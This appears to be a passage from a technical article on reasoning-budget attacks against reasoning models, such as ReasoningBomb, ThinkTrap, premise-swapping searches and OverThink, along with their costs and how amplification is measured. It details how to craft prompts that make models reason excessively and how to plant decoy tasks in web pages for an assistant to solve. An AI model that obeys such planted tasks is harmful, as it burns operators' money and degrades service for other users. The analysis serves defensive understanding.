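# Attacks on the reasoning budget and output channels of reasoning models

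## How reasoning models spend tokens and deliver their output

A reasoning model is a large language model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. In its developer guide, OpenAI recommends such models for complex problem solving, coding, scientific work and agents, which are programs in which a model carries out a task over many steps. Language models read and write text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The tokens that make up a model's reasoning are called reasoning tokens, and OpenAI says a response usually uses from a few hundred to tens of thousands of them. Together they form the reasoning trace. The reasoning budget is the amount of reasoning that a model uses, or is allowed to use, on one request.

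How much a model writes depends on its input, which attackers can exploit. A reasoning-budget attack changes how much a model reasons or what it reasons about. It may lengthen the reasoning trace, cut it short or fill it with irrelevant work. Other attacks use the model's output, for instance through a required format or a link that carries private data out of an application. Nearly all of these attacks rely on ordinary product features.

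### One request from prompt to delivery

For example, a shop might run a customer assistant on a rented model. The shop is the operator, which runs the application and pays for tokens, and the company that serves the model is the provider. A customer asks whether a certain kettle suits hard water. The application sends the provider the shop's standing instructions, the customer's question and the text of two web pages about kettles. The model receives all of this as one sequence of input tokens.

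Generation then follows an order that Valluri, Nguyen and Grover (2026), in *Self-Speculation for Faster Reasoning Models*, set out. The model samples the trace token by token until it produces an end-of-thinking token. It then samples the answer in the same way until it produces an end-of-sequence token. Write $q$ for the input and $o = (o_1, \ldots, o_l)$ for the whole output, first the trace and then the answer. The probability of that output is

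$$p_\theta(o \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{l} p_\theta(o_t \mid q, o_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $o_{<t}$ for all the output tokens before the $t$-th. Every token depends on the entire input and on everything the model has written so far, and the end-of-thinking token is no exception.

The model largely determines how long it reasons, because its reasoning trace ends when it samples an end-of-reasoning marker. In the basic scheme, nothing measures the question's difficulty beforehand and sets a length. The input affects the chance of sampling the marker at every step. A hard question makes an early marker unlikely, and a web page that contains a hard question may have the same effect, even if the user asked about something else. Serving software can override the model by inserting the marker after a fixed number of tokens, which researchers call budget forcing.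 The model then answers from a partial trace.

After the marker, the model writes either an answer or a tool call, a machine-readable request for the application to do something, such as check the shop's stock. The application runs the tool, adds the result to the input and sends a new request, and the model may reason again before its next step. One question from one customer can therefore set off several requests, each with its own reasoning. Some of that reasoning also comes back as input, so an operator can pay for it first as output and again as input. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models by default reread available reasoning from earlier turns. *Steering thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, lists earlier thinking that remains in context as billed input.

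The reasoning an application receives varies by provider. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning. Anthropic returns a summary or an empty field, depending on a display setting, and Google offers optional summaries for its Gemini models. Together AI, which hosts models from other developers, returns the reasoning trace as readable text in a field separate from the answer.

### Effort settings and token limits

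Providers give operators two kinds of control over length. An effort setting influences how much the model tends to reason, while an output-token limit stops generation at a fixed count, even if the model hasn't finished. This difference matters for nearly every attack on the reasoning budget.

OpenAI's effort setting can range from "none" through "low", "medium" and "high" to "max", though not every model accepts every value; GPT-6 Astra, for example, rejects "none". Within each level, the model still uses fewer tokens for simple tasks and more for complex ones. Anthropic describes effort as soft guidance that does not guarantee a token count. Its models assess each request and may skip reasoning altogether, while at the highest level only the overall output limit constrains the length of thinking. Google's Gemini models also adjust their reasoning to the request by default, and their lowest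 level, "minimal", does not guarantee that reasoning is off. The older Gemini 2.5 models accept a numerical thinking budget, up to 32,768 tokens for Gemini 2.5 Pro, but Google warns that a model might go over or under it.

According to Anthropic, developers can also make its models think more or less often by adding plain sentences to the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions) or to a user's message. This advice concerns text that developers write on purpose, but the model reads text from third parties in the same sequence, and nothing in the advice suggests that only the operator's sentences have this effect.

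A model's default reasoning setting can change an operator's bill even when the application stays the same. AWS's documentation page *Adaptive thinking* warns that Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 have reasoning on unless the operator turns it off. An application moved unchanged from Claude Sonnet 4.6 to either model therefore starts producing thinking tokens, which the operator pays for.

The firm control is the output-token limit, which at OpenAI covers reasoning, visible text and formatting tokens together. Each model also has a built-in ceiling, which is 128,000 output tokens for the model described on OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* page. A limit cuts off the output but doesn't make the reasoning more efficient. If the reasoning uses up the allowance, OpenAI's service returns a response with the status "incomplete", possibly before any visible text, and the operator still pays for the input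 and the reasoning. To avoid this, OpenAI recommends that developers who are starting out reserve at least 25,000 tokens for reasoning and output. This is sensible for ordinary use, but a 25,000-token reserve also lets an attacker waste up to that many tokens.

The limit also applies to each request separately. Anthropic points out that in a tool-use loop, it therefore does not cap the tokens generated over the whole turn. Ten requests, each capped at 25,000 tokens, can generate 250,000 in total.

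### What a request costs

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningBomb*, give a first-order model of the provider's cost for one request. In slightly simplified notation it reads

$$C \approx k\,(L_{\text{in}} + L_{\text{r}} + L_{\text{out}}).$$

Here $C$ is the cost of the request, $L_{\text{in}}$ is the number of input tokens, $L_{\text{r}}$ is the number of reasoning tokens, and $L_{\text{out}}$ is the number of tokens in the final answer. The constant $k$ is the effective cost per token, which covers computation, memory and energy. An attack that prolongs reasoning raises $L_{\text{r}}$ and can leave $L_{\text{in}}$ and $L_{\text{out}}$ almost unchanged.

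Amplification measures the size of such an attack as the ratio of the tokens it causes to a baseline. Published papers use both the normal number of reasoning tokens and the length of the prompt as baselines, so an amplification figure means little without its baseline. For example, if a 1,000-token prompt normally leads to 2,000 reasoning tokens but leads to 20,000 under attack, the amplification is tenfold relative to the normal run and twentyfold relative to the prompt length.

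The single constant $k$ treats all tokens alike, although generating a token costs more than reading one. The reason is not simply a larger amount of arithmetic. For the transformer, the architecture behind most language models, Liu and colleagues give these leading-order costs:

$$C_{\text{read}} = O(L_{\text{in}}^2 d + L_{\text{in}} d^2),$$

$$C_{\text{generate}} = O(G L_{\text{in}} d + G^2 d + G d^2), \qquad G = L_{\text{r}} + L_{\text{out}}.$$

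Here $d$ is the width of the model's internal vectors and $G$ is the number of generated tokens. In the second line, the first term is for comparing new tokens with the input, the next is for comparing them with each other, and the last is for the feed-forward layers, which process each token separately. The two lines have much the same form, so reading ten thousand tokens and writing ten thousand take similar amounts of arithmetic.

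The hardware can process all the input tokens at the same time because they already exist, but it has to generate output tokens one at a time because each depends on those before it. At every step it loads the model's weights from memory, along with the key-value cache, a store of intermediate results for all earlier tokens. Liu and colleagues note that this memory traffic makes the time per generated token grow roughly in line with the total length of the context. Valluri and colleagues identify the repeated generation step as the main cause of delay. Because of the $G^2$ term, the total work for very long traces grows faster than their length, so the linear model underestimates it in exactly the cases that an attacker wants to bring about.

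Prices reflect the asymmetry, though only roughly, because they also include the provider's margin. OpenAI charges developers \$10 per million input tokens and \$50 per million output tokens for GPT-6 Astra. Google charges \$0.75 and \$3.75 for Gemini 3.8 Flash until the end of 2026, with thinking tokens included in the output price. The ratio is five to one in both cases, but eight to one for GPT-5.3 on OpenAI's rate card for business customers who pay by the token. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, even when the customer sees only a summary or nothing.

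Under such a tariff the operator's bill, leaving aside discounts for cached input and separate tool fees, is

$$\text{charge} = r_{\text{in}} L_{\text{in}} + r_{\text{out}}(L_{\text{r}} + L_{\text{out}}),$$

with $r_{\text{in}}$ and $r_{\text{out}}$ as the prices per input and output token. Let the kettle question take 1,000 input tokens and 500 answer tokens on GPT-6 Astra. With 2,000 reasoning tokens it costs 13.5 cents. With 20,000 it costs about \$1.04, nearly eight times as much, and the customer may read the same answer word for word. A request that runs to the model's ceiling of 128,000 output tokens costs about \$6.41. Higher effort does not change the price per token, as OpenAI notes on the rate card, but it can change how many tokens the model uses.

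### Who pays for the extra reasoning

Under per-token billing, the operator pays for the model's reasoning, but someone else often causes it, such as the customer who typed the question or the author of a web page that the assistant read. The provider collects revenue on the wasted tokens but gives up computing capacity that its other customers could have used.

Liu and colleagues argue that a flat subscription shifts nearly all of the marginal cost to the provider, because the fee hardly depends on how much computation each question takes. They illustrate the point with a remark by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that users' politeness to ChatGPT was costing the company "tens of millions of dollars". The remark concerns pleasantries rather than long reasoning, so it supports the direction of the argument but is weak evidence for the size of the effect. The argument also needs qualifying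 for current plans, because OpenAI's rate card refers to five-hour and weekly limits on the usage included in plans, and to modes that draw down a subscriber's allowance faster. Where such an allowance tracks consumption, a successful reasoning-budget attack uses up part of the subscriber's allowance, and the provider's loss stops at the limit.

On a free tier, the provider pays the full computing cost. Google offers several Gemini models with free input and output, within usage limits, and uses the content to improve its products.

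*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of this research, lists lower throughput and higher operating costs as harms to providers, and slower responses, unstable availability and larger bills as harms to users. It cites the launch of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, when heavy traffic and an underestimate of the resources its reasoning would need together overloaded the service, although no attacker was involved. The survey's only source for this episode is a post on the website of Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange, which is weak evidence that the demands of reasoning contributed to the overload.

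### The output plane

Research on constrained decoding, in which software blocks any token that would break a required format, already divides language-model systems into a data plane and a control plane. In *When Grammar Guides the Attack*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) define the data plane as the ordinary process of taking in a prompt and returning text. They define the control plane as the formatting constraints that guide structured output, such as a schema listing the fields the output must have.

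The term "output plane" is a working definition and not an established standard term. It covers everything that a model emits and every control over what it may emit. The control plane of Zhang and colleagues falls inside it, and so does the response half of their data plane, but the prompt does not. The parts are these:

- The reasoning trace, whether the provider returns it as readable text, as a summary or as an encrypted block that the application sends back with the next request.
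- The answer, the text meant for the user.
- Structured output, which has to match a list of permitted choices, a text pattern, a JSON schema (a description of named fields and their types) or a formal grammar.
- Tool calls, through which the model's output becomes an action such as a search, a payment or an email.
- Rendered links and images. An application may turn an address in the model's text into a live link or load a picture from it automatically, and the request for that picture delivers whatever data the address contains to the server behind it.
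- Length and timing. Liu and colleagues point out that outsiders can observe response time and token counts, and both give information about a trace that nobody outside the provider can read.

The controls include output schemas, token limits and prefill, which is text that somebody places at the start of the model's own output for the model to continue. (Engineers also use "prefill" for the phase in which the hardware reads the input. The two meanings have nothing to do with each other.)

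### Basic security terms

In *direct prompt injection*, the attacker writes the manipulative text into the prompt, usually as a user of the application who wants the model to disregard the operator's instructions. In *indirect prompt injection*, the attacker places instructions or tasks in content, such as a web page, file or email, that the model later reads while handling someone else's innocent request. The kettle customer would be the victim of an indirect injection if an attacker had written one of the two web pages for this purpose.

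An attacker with *black-box* access can send inputs and observe the outputs, including their length and timing, but cannot look inside the model. An attacker with *white-box* access also has the model's weights and can compute how a small change in the input would alter the output. Anyone can have white-box access to a model whose developer publishes the weights. Zhang and colleagues find in their survey that most research on resource attacks against language models uses white-box methods, which makes it hard to judge the risk to commercial services that offer only black-box access. Some attackers work around the lack of white-box access by preparing an attack on an open model and then trying it on a closed one.

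*Denial of service* is an attack that makes a service unavailable or slow for legitimate users by exhausting a resource it needs. With reasoning models, that resource is computing time, and a few requests that require long computation may exhaust it as effectively as many small ones. *Denial of wallet* is an attack that runs up the victim's usage costs, even if the service stays available.

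## Prompts that make a model reason far too long

In the most direct attack on the reasoning budget, the attacker uses an ordinary account to send a short question that makes the model reason for perhaps 20,000 tokens. The attacker has no use for the answer and only wants to use up computing time that the provider or an operator pays for.

Liu and colleagues call this a prompt-induced inference-time denial of service ("inference" means running a trained model). In their threat model, the attacker sends prompts that follow the content rules and stay within each account's message limit, without stealing passwords or exploiting software faults. The attacker may hold several subscriptions to get around the limit.

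### Floods, overthinking and sponge examples

Providers can reduce the damage from a flood of requests by limiting how many each account sends. In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) designed an attack to stay under such limits, which they put at about ten requests a minute for commercial services. They call the result a slow denial of service, in which a few requests each occupy the hardware for a long time.

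Reasoning models can overthink even without an attacker. *Inducing Overthink* (Wang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reviews several studies of this. Chen and colleagues showed in 2024 that models of the o1 type, OpenAI's first reasoning models, write disproportionately long traces. Fan and colleagues found in 2025 that reasoning models tend to reason in circles when a question lacks a necessary premise, instead of pointing out the gap. Attackers exploit this weakness by looking for inputs that trigger overthinking and sending them to the model.

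Inputs that waste computation predate reasoning models. In 2021 Shumailov and colleagues introduced sponge examples, inputs that increase a neural network's energy use and delay. Wang and colleagues report an increase of up to 6,000 times in a real translation service. Some sponge examples pack many tokens into one input sequence, which burdens models that have separate parts for reading and writing. Li and colleagues point out that this doesn't work on today's usual language models, which lack that division. Later attacks kept language models writing by lowering the probability of the end-of-sequence token, but they generally needed the model's weights and produced gibberish prompts.

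Engorgio's prompts worked poorly when Liu and colleagues tried them on ten models without adapting them to each. The models generated between 282 and 731 tokens on average, depending on the prompt length, which is fewer than they generated for simple factual questions. An attack on a reasoning model can instead use a comprehensible problem that the model can't easily finish, so that it keeps reasoning.

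### An honest user with a hard question

Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful if it causes a pathologically long output and a high ratio of output to input. A mathematics student's question about a competition problem arguably meets both conditions. On 30 problems from the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the ten models they tested generated an average of 11,926 tokens per problem from prompts of about 123 tokens.

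The definition therefore has to include purpose. An attacker chooses or writes a question because it makes the model reason at length, and would send it even if the answer were worthless, whereas the student wants the answer and would be glad to get it in 500 tokens.

The text of a prompt often doesn't show whether an attacker or an ordinary user wrote it. Some of the attack prompts that Liu and colleagues publish are riddles with contradictory conditions, but others look like normal homework exercises in counting or mechanics. A provider sees the prompt, the length of the output and the account's history. The history may be the best evidence of the three, since a student rarely submits hundreds of unrelated puzzles and ignores every answer.

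### Three yardsticks called amplification

Researchers use the word "amplification" for at least three different ratios. Let $G(x)$ be the number of tokens, reasoning and answer together, that a model generates in response to a prompt $x$ of $L_{\text{in}}(x)$ tokens, and let a bar denote an average over many prompts. The ratios are

$$A_{\text{input}} = \frac{G(x)}{L_{\text{in}}(x)}, \qquad A_{\text{benign}} = \frac{\overline{G}_{\text{attack}}}{\overline{G}_{\text{benign}}}, \qquad A_{\text{same}} = \frac{G(q \text{ with the attack})}{G(q)}.$$

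The ratio of output to input, $A_{\text{input}}$, comes from network security. There, an attacker sends a small request to a third party's server, which sends a much larger reply to the victim. Liu and colleagues cite factors of 50 to 100 for attacks that use the internet's name servers. With language models, the ratio is high even without an attack. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the ten models generated an average of 1,158 tokens for questions of about 32 tokens, a ratio of 36. The ratio for AIME problems is 97, so a ratio in the hundreds is less dramatic than it sounds.

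The comparison with benign queries, $A_{\text{benign}}$, is closer to what a provider cares about, which is how much more an attacker costs than a normal customer. The result depends on which benign queries are used. The version of ReasoningBomb that produced the longest outputs averaged 18,759 output tokens, which is 16 times the figure for SimpleQA, 4.4 times that for SimpleBench (a set of trick questions that need some thought), and 1.6 times that for AIME.

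Only $A_{\text{same}}$ isolates the effect of an attack, because it compares the same query with and without the attack. It suits attacks that add something to an existing request. OverThink, in which a third party plants a decoy task in content that the model reads, reaches an $A_{\text{same}}$ of up to 46. ReasoningBomb has no $A_{\text{same}}$ because its prompt is the whole query, so there is no clean version to compare it with. Its figure of 287 is a different measure and can't be compared with OverThink's 46.

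### ReasoningBomb and its three requirements

ReasoningBomb, which Liu and colleagues list for the ACM CCS 2026 security conference, is a language model trained to write puzzles that make reasoning models think for far too long. They derive its design from amplification, stealthiness and optimizability, three properties they say every practical attack of this kind must have. They offer formal proofs for all three, but these are weaker than the experiments.

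For amplification, they assume an attack that always drives the model to its output limit. The ratio of output to input is then the limit divided by the length of the prompt, so shorter prompts give higher ratios. They conclude that shorter prompts also cost the provider more. Their cost model for this argument is

$$C = aL_{\text{in}} + b\,(L_{\text{in}}G + G^2),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are constants for reading and generating. If $G$ stays fixed at the limit, a smaller $L_{\text{in}}$ makes $C$ smaller, which is the opposite of their conclusion. It holds only where the prompt and the output share one context window and the model fills all of it, because each token saved in the prompt then makes room for another generated one. Short prompts are still convenient for an attacker, who may have to pay for input or fit within an input limit.

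Stealthiness means that the prompts and the resulting traces should resemble ordinary traffic. Liu and colleagues measure the resemblance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence $\Delta$, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. If half of the traffic is malicious, even the best possible detector has an error rate of at least

$$\frac{1 - \sqrt{1 - e^{-\Delta}}}{2},$$

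which approaches one half, or pure guessing, as $\Delta$ approaches zero. This part is sound. They also claim that a large $\Delta$ makes detection easy, and that is false in general. Suppose that one attack prompt in a thousand contains a word that no honest user ever writes, while the other 999 look exactly like honest prompts. The divergence is then infinite, but a detector can recognise only the one prompt. The practical advice survives anyway, because simple filters do catch gibberish.

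The argument for optimizability is that improving prompts by trial and error gets slower as the prompts get better, because the attacker has to wait for the model to finish each answer. On a server with eight A100 graphics processors, the time per trial rose from 23 seconds to 191 seconds over seven increasingly strong prompts. Liu and colleagues infer that a practical attack needs a test of prompt quality that takes constant time. But ThinkTrap works without one by limiting the length of the output during the search, and the genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues does so by using only about 60 queries.

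### Predicting the length of a trace

The most original part of ReasoningBomb is its solution to the waiting problem, a forecast of how long a model will reason that takes little compute. After a model has read a prompt and before it generates anything, its internal state already contains some information about how long its reasoning trace will be. Liu and colleagues had a model write about 1,000 puzzles, gave them to DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, an openly available reasoning model, and recorded how long it reasoned about each. They then trained a small neural network to predict the logarithm of that length from the model's internal state at the last token of the prompt.

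The forecasts are rough but accurate enough for the training method, which depends mainly on ranking puzzles within a group. Liu and colleagues emphasise a correlation of 0.75 between predicted and actual length, but that figure comes from the puzzles they used for training. The correlation was 0.56 both on puzzles held back from training and on a different model, Qwen3-32B. Given two puzzles, the predictor picked the one that produced the longer response about 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

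Liu and colleagues report that a forecast takes about 0.2 milliseconds. This is so fast that the figure probably covers only the small network, not the pass through the 32-billion-parameter model that supplies the internal state. More importantly, the time wouldn't grow with the strength of the attack even if that pass were included.

The attacker model is Qwen3-8B, a small open reasoning model. It first learns from examples to keep its puzzles short. In reinforcement learning, it then writes groups of puzzles and gets a higher reward for those with a long predicted reasoning trace. Puzzles over the length limit get no reward, and a penalty for drifting away from the original model keeps the language natural. The model also gets a reward for puzzles that differ from the rest of the group. Without that reward, it ended up writing nearly the same puzzle repeatedly, which would let a provider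 recognise it and reuse stored work.

### Results on ten models

Liu and colleagues trained three versions, with prompt limits of 128, 256 and 512 tokens, and sampled 150 puzzles from each. They sent every puzzle to each open model three times, but sent only a tenth of the puzzles to the commercial services, to avoid burdening them. Puzzles from the 256-token version produced the longest outputs on average. The table gives the average number of generated tokens, including both reasoning and answer, for that version and for two kinds of ordinary question.

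| Model | SimpleQA | AIME 2024 | ReasoningBomb (256) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 195 | 3,738 | 4,148 |
| Kimi-K2 | 48 | 3,325 | 2,688 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 791 | 18,136 | 21,538 |
| MiniMax-M2 | 947 | 17,760 | 30,924 |
| Nemotron-3 Nano | 4,464 | 23,191 | 28,537 |
| Qwen3-30B | 1,328 | 17,104 | 22,597 |
| Qwen3-32B | 1,394 | 12,662 | 24,024 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 401 | 9,591 | 24,701 |
| GPT-5 | 1,232 | 2,222 | 6,783 |
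| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 781 | 11,534 | 21,646 |
| Average | 1,158 | 11,926 | 18,759 |

The attack affects DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi-K2, which are not reasoning models, little more than an AIME problem does. On the eight reasoning models, the reasoning traces alone averaged 19,263 tokens. GPT-5, which ran at medium effort, used less than a third as many tokens as the other two commercial models. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, Liu and colleagues count only 6,933 of the 24,701 tokens as reasoning, so by that count the attack mostly lengthened the visible answer.

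The headline ratio of generated tokens to prompt tokens, 286.7, and the headline token count come from different versions of the attack. The 128-token version turned prompts of about 60 tokens into 17,096 generated tokens. The 256-token version generated more, but its prompts averaged 180 tokens, so its ratio is only 104. The 512-token version generated 17,570 tokens, with a ratio of 47. All three put nearly the same load on the provider, and the sixfold difference in the ratio comes almost entirely from prompt length.

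Liu and colleagues also say that their attack makes models generate 6 to 7 times as many tokens as benign queries do. This figure matches dividing by the average of SimpleQA and SimpleBench, about 2,700 tokens. It is a fairer summary than 286.7, but it depends on weighting the two question sets equally, and nobody has shown that this mix resembles a real service's traffic.

Training the attacker accounts for a modest part of the effect. When Liu and colleagues asked the untrained Qwen3-8B, with its reasoning switched off, to write puzzles that would keep a model thinking, the puzzles caused an average of 13,904 tokens, about three quarters of what the trained attacker achieved. With reasoning switched on, the untrained model's puzzles caused 12,201. A patient person with a free chatbot could therefore achieve most of the effect without any machine learning, which makes the attack easier to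 carry out than the elaborate method suggests. Comparing the trained attacker with trivia questions therefore overstates the danger that training adds.

The open models had to stop at 32,768 tokens. On Nemotron-3 Nano, the 128-token version averaged 32,530, so most of those traces might have gone on for longer. The sample for each commercial model was 15 attack prompts and three AIME problems, which is too small for a precise comparison. All three commercial models date from 2025, and their makers have since released successors.

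The money at stake in a single request is small. At an illustrative price of \$20 per million output tokens, 18,759 tokens cost

$$18{,}759 \times \frac{\$20}{1{,}000{,}000} \approx \$0.38.$$

An average SimpleQA question costs about 2 cents at the same price, and an average AIME problem about 24 cents. An attacker would need some 26,700 requests to run up a \$10,000 bill. At 100 such requests per account per day, that would take 267 accounts one day, or one account most of a year. An operator with a small budget could still be harmed much sooner, especially if its application answers anonymous visitors.

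### Attacks that search by querying the target

Two attacks use the model's actual outputs to find better prompts: ThinkTrap, presented at the NDSS security conference in February 2026, and the genetic algorithm of Wang and colleagues, published at the machine-learning conference ICML the same year. The *ThinkTrap* conference slides (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) give the price of such a search. The table compares both attacks with ReasoningBomb.

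| Attack | What the attacker needs | Cost of preparation | Measured result |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReasoningBomb (Liu and colleagues) | An open model to train against; no queries to the target | Training an 8-billion-parameter model once | 18,759 generated tokens on average, about 7 times the benign average |
| ThinkTrap (Li and colleagues) | Queries to the target and the length of its output | 10,000 to 100,000 tokens, or about \$0.10 to \$0.50, per prompt | Longer outputs than four rival methods on seven of eight models, with a limit of 4,096 tokens |
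| Genetic algorithm (Wang and colleagues) | Queries to the target and readable output, or an open substitute model | About 60 queries per target model | 1.3 to 24.8 times the average output for the original questions |

ThinkTrap searches for prompts that make a model produce long outputs. A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, and a prompt of several tokens as a longer list. Searching through hundreds of thousands of numbers would take far too many queries, so Li and colleagues search among much shorter lists. A fixed random formula expands each short list to full size, and the program then picks the real tokens whose numbers are closest, using the vocabulary of an openly available model. It sends the resulting prompt to the target model and counts the tokens in the reply. An evolutionary search keeps the short lists that led to long outputs and tries new ones near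 them.

This procedure doesn't require the prompt to make sense, and Wang and colleagues describe the resulting prompts as hard to read. A filter for unnatural text might catch them more easily than it would catch a well-formed puzzle. But the attacker needs no feedback except the length of the output. The method also worked on Llama 3.2, a small model without a reasoning phase, so it exploits long output in general. Li and colleagues failed to attack older models such as Llama 2, which they attribute to those models' inability to write long enough outputs.

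The 4,096-token limit makes the result hard to interpret. Li and colleagues chose it because they lacked computing power, and it prevents them from showing the "infinite thinking" of their title. On the reasoning models that Liu and colleagues tested, outputs for ordinary AIME problems usually ran well past 4,096 tokens. An output cut off at the limit might have been about to end, or it might have continued for another 30,000 tokens. The experiment does show that a search can find such prompts quickly and cheaply. For some targets the search may even be free, because other companies host the open models and offer free usage.

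Wang and colleagues break the logic of school and competition mathematics problems. A model first splits each problem into its premises and its final question. An algorithm then swaps questions or premises between problems, deletes a premise, or inserts one from elsewhere, so a problem about apples may end with a question about train times. It sends the results to the target model and keeps those that score highest on two measures, the length of the reasoning and the number of words that signal hesitation or self-correction. Using both measures worked better than length alone. However, counting these words requires readable text, and a provider that hides the reasoning trace withholds most of it.

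The headline figure, a 26.1-fold increase, is for the longest output from DeepSeek-R1 on the MATH benchmark, which grew from 467 tokens to 12,206. The average grew by nearly the same factor, from 355 to 8,817, but this was the largest increase among the twelve combinations of model and benchmark. OpenAI's o3 went from 416 to 1,618 tokens on MATH, and Gemini 2.5 Flash from 455 to 594 on SVAMP, a set of simple word problems.

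Even the baselines for a single model vary. Wang and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1 used an average of 202 tokens on the unmodified SVAMP problems in their main results, but 685 in a separate experiment. Their attack raised the average to 3,589 tokens, 17.8 times the lower baseline and 5.2 times the higher one.

Wang and colleagues also compare their method with problems from which people had removed a premise by hand. They summarise the gain in output length as 3.2 times for the handmade problems and 26.1 times for their own. But on the same model and benchmark that gave 26.1, the longest output for a handmade problem was 6,769 tokens, or 14.5 times the baseline. The automated search therefore roughly doubled the effect of deleting a premise, which is useful to an attacker but far less than the eightfold improvement the summary figures suggest. Honest users could also trigger this effect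 by accident, because people often forget to include a number in a question.

The attack transfers between models. When Wang and colleagues developed problems on Qwen3-14B, a small open model, and sent them unchanged to four larger ones, average outputs on SVAMP grew by 2.3 times on Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.6 times on DeepSeek-R1, 7.1 times on o3 and 8.1 times on Qwen3-Thinking. Attackers can therefore search for effective problems on their own hardware, where the target's provider can't detect them. ReasoningBomb also relies on this transfer: its predictor learned from a single open model, and its puzzles worked on all three commercial models. Both results suggest that reasoning models share a weakness for problems that are hard to bring to a clear conclusion, and that keeping a model's weights secret offers little protection.

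### How much of a service an attacker can occupy

A provider needs to know what happens to other customers when some of the traffic is malicious. Let $f$ be the malicious share of all requests, and let $a$ be the cost of a malicious request relative to a benign one. If a benign request costs one unit, then $N$ requests cost $faN$ units for the malicious part and $(1-f)N$ for the rest. The attacker's share of the computing time is therefore

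$$\text{share} = \frac{fa}{fa + 1 - f}.$$

Liu and colleagues simulated such a mixture on a server with eight A100 processors. They used 100 SimpleQA questions as the benign traffic and replaced up to 10% of them with puzzles from the 256-token version of ReasoningBomb. With a limit of 32,768 tokens per response and 10% malicious requests, the puzzles took up 64.3% of the computing time, and the number of benign requests served per minute fell by half, from 8.52 to 4.28. Solving the formula for $a$ gives

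$$a = \frac{0.643 \times 0.9}{0.1 \times 0.357} \approx 16.$$

This agrees with the token counts, because 18,759 tokens are about 16 times the SimpleQA average. The result depends heavily on the choice of benign traffic. If the honest customers had asked questions like those in SimpleBench, $a$ would be about 4.4, and the same 10% of malicious requests would take about 33% of the time. With AIME problems as the normal traffic, the attackers' share of the time would be 15%, not much more than their share of the requests.

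A lower response limit reduces $a$ directly. With a limit of 4,096 tokens, the puzzles took 27.4% of the time, which corresponds to an $a$ of 3.4. However, such a limit would also cut off many traces from legitimate requests.

An $a$ of 16 is a rough estimate even for this server, because the simulation was small and its numbers don't fit together perfectly. With 1% malicious requests, or a single puzzle among 100 requests, the implied $a$ is 26. Benign throughput also fell less than the reported share of computing time implies. If benign requests had only 35.7% of the computing time left, the server should have completed about 3 of them per minute, but it completed 4.28. Perhaps the puzzles happened to replace some unusually slow SimpleQA questions.

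Applying the simulation's result to a commercial provider requires further assumptions. In the simulation, each request occupied all eight processors, and the next had to wait until it finished. Commercial servers usually process many requests together, so a long trace takes up memory and a share of the processing time without blocking other users. A large provider can also spread the load over many machines, add capacity or suspend an account, none of which the simulation includes. The simulation could also understate the harm, because waiting times rise steeply when a system is close to full capacity, and a small extra load may then cause disproportionate delays.

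ThinkTrap's most striking figures have the same limitation. Li and colleagues report that throughput fell to 1% of normal, the delay before the first token grew up to a hundredfold, and some processes crashed. These results come from a private server with 16 processors that received five to ten malicious requests a minute. Ten requests a minute, at 4,096 tokens each, would generate about 680 tokens per second, which a provider with thousands of processors would hardly notice. On the commercial services, Li and colleagues measured only output length, as did Liu and colleagues, who deliberately kept their tests small.

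The most important unknown is $f$, the share of requests that are malicious. One determined person could plausibly send 10% of a day's requests to a small company's chatbot, but reaching that share at a provider with millions of users would take an enormous number of accounts. If one request in a thousand were malicious and $a$ were 16, the attackers would use about 1.6% of the computing time.

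## Overthinking planted by third parties

An attacker who sends prompts directly needs accounts, which the provider can suspend, but one who plants the prompts in a web page does not. If an assistant reads the page while answering someone else's question, it wastes reasoning on that person's request, and the provider's records show only an ordinary customer. The result of a tool call can also trigger the extra reasoning, as can the model's own weights if somebody has tampered with its training data.

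Suppose one of the two web pages in the kettle example contains a long number puzzle and a reason why the reader has to solve it first. The shop's assistant solves the puzzle in its reasoning trace, then correctly tells the customer that the kettle suits hard water. The shop pays for the several thousand tokens used to solve the puzzle.

The increases in this section compare the same question with and without the planted text ($A_{\text{same}}$), and they count reasoning tokens unless otherwise noted.

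### Why a correct answer hides the attack

*Deep Learning Latency Attacks and Defenses* (Gu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveys attacks that slow down neural networks. It points out that a monitor that checks only the quality of a system's results may miss an attack that mainly increases computation, so the monitor would also have to watch signals like timing or repetition. The survey compares these attacks with an older kind of software attack, in which a small, valid input drives a program into its slowest case.

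The user sees the answer and the delay. The operator sees the token count but often not the reasoning trace. The provider sees a long trace, but a hard question with no attack could also have produced it.

A correct result also keeps the attack going. In *OTora*, a study of attacks that slow down agents, Li, Mu and colleagues (2026) observe that wrong actions often trigger an error, a fallback or a refusal. These end the run early and limit the waste, so the paper counts early failure as a success for the defence.

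However, the attack can cause delays that a user would notice. In one of their tests, a shopping agent needed 325 seconds for a task that normally took 30. But the user wouldn't know whether a malicious page or a busy server had caused the delay.

### How OverThink plants a decoy task

The best-studied attack of this kind is OverThink, a form of indirect prompt injection that Kumar, Roh and colleagues (*OverThink*, 2025) have since extended to models released in 2026. The attacker alters a source that an application will read, such as a wiki page, an email or a document, and has only black-box access to the target model or a substitute for it. The attack suits questions that depend on outside information, such as what people are saying about a company's shares, but not requests the model can fulfil without reading anything, such as writing a story about unicorns.

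Let $q$ be the user's question, $z$ the original content and $R(q,z)$ the number of reasoning tokens the model spends on both. The attacker looks for altered content $z^*$ that solves

$$z^* = \arg\max_{z'} \; \mathbb{E}\,[R(q, z')] \quad \text{subject to} \quad y(q,z') \approx y(q,z), \quad G(z') = G(z).$$

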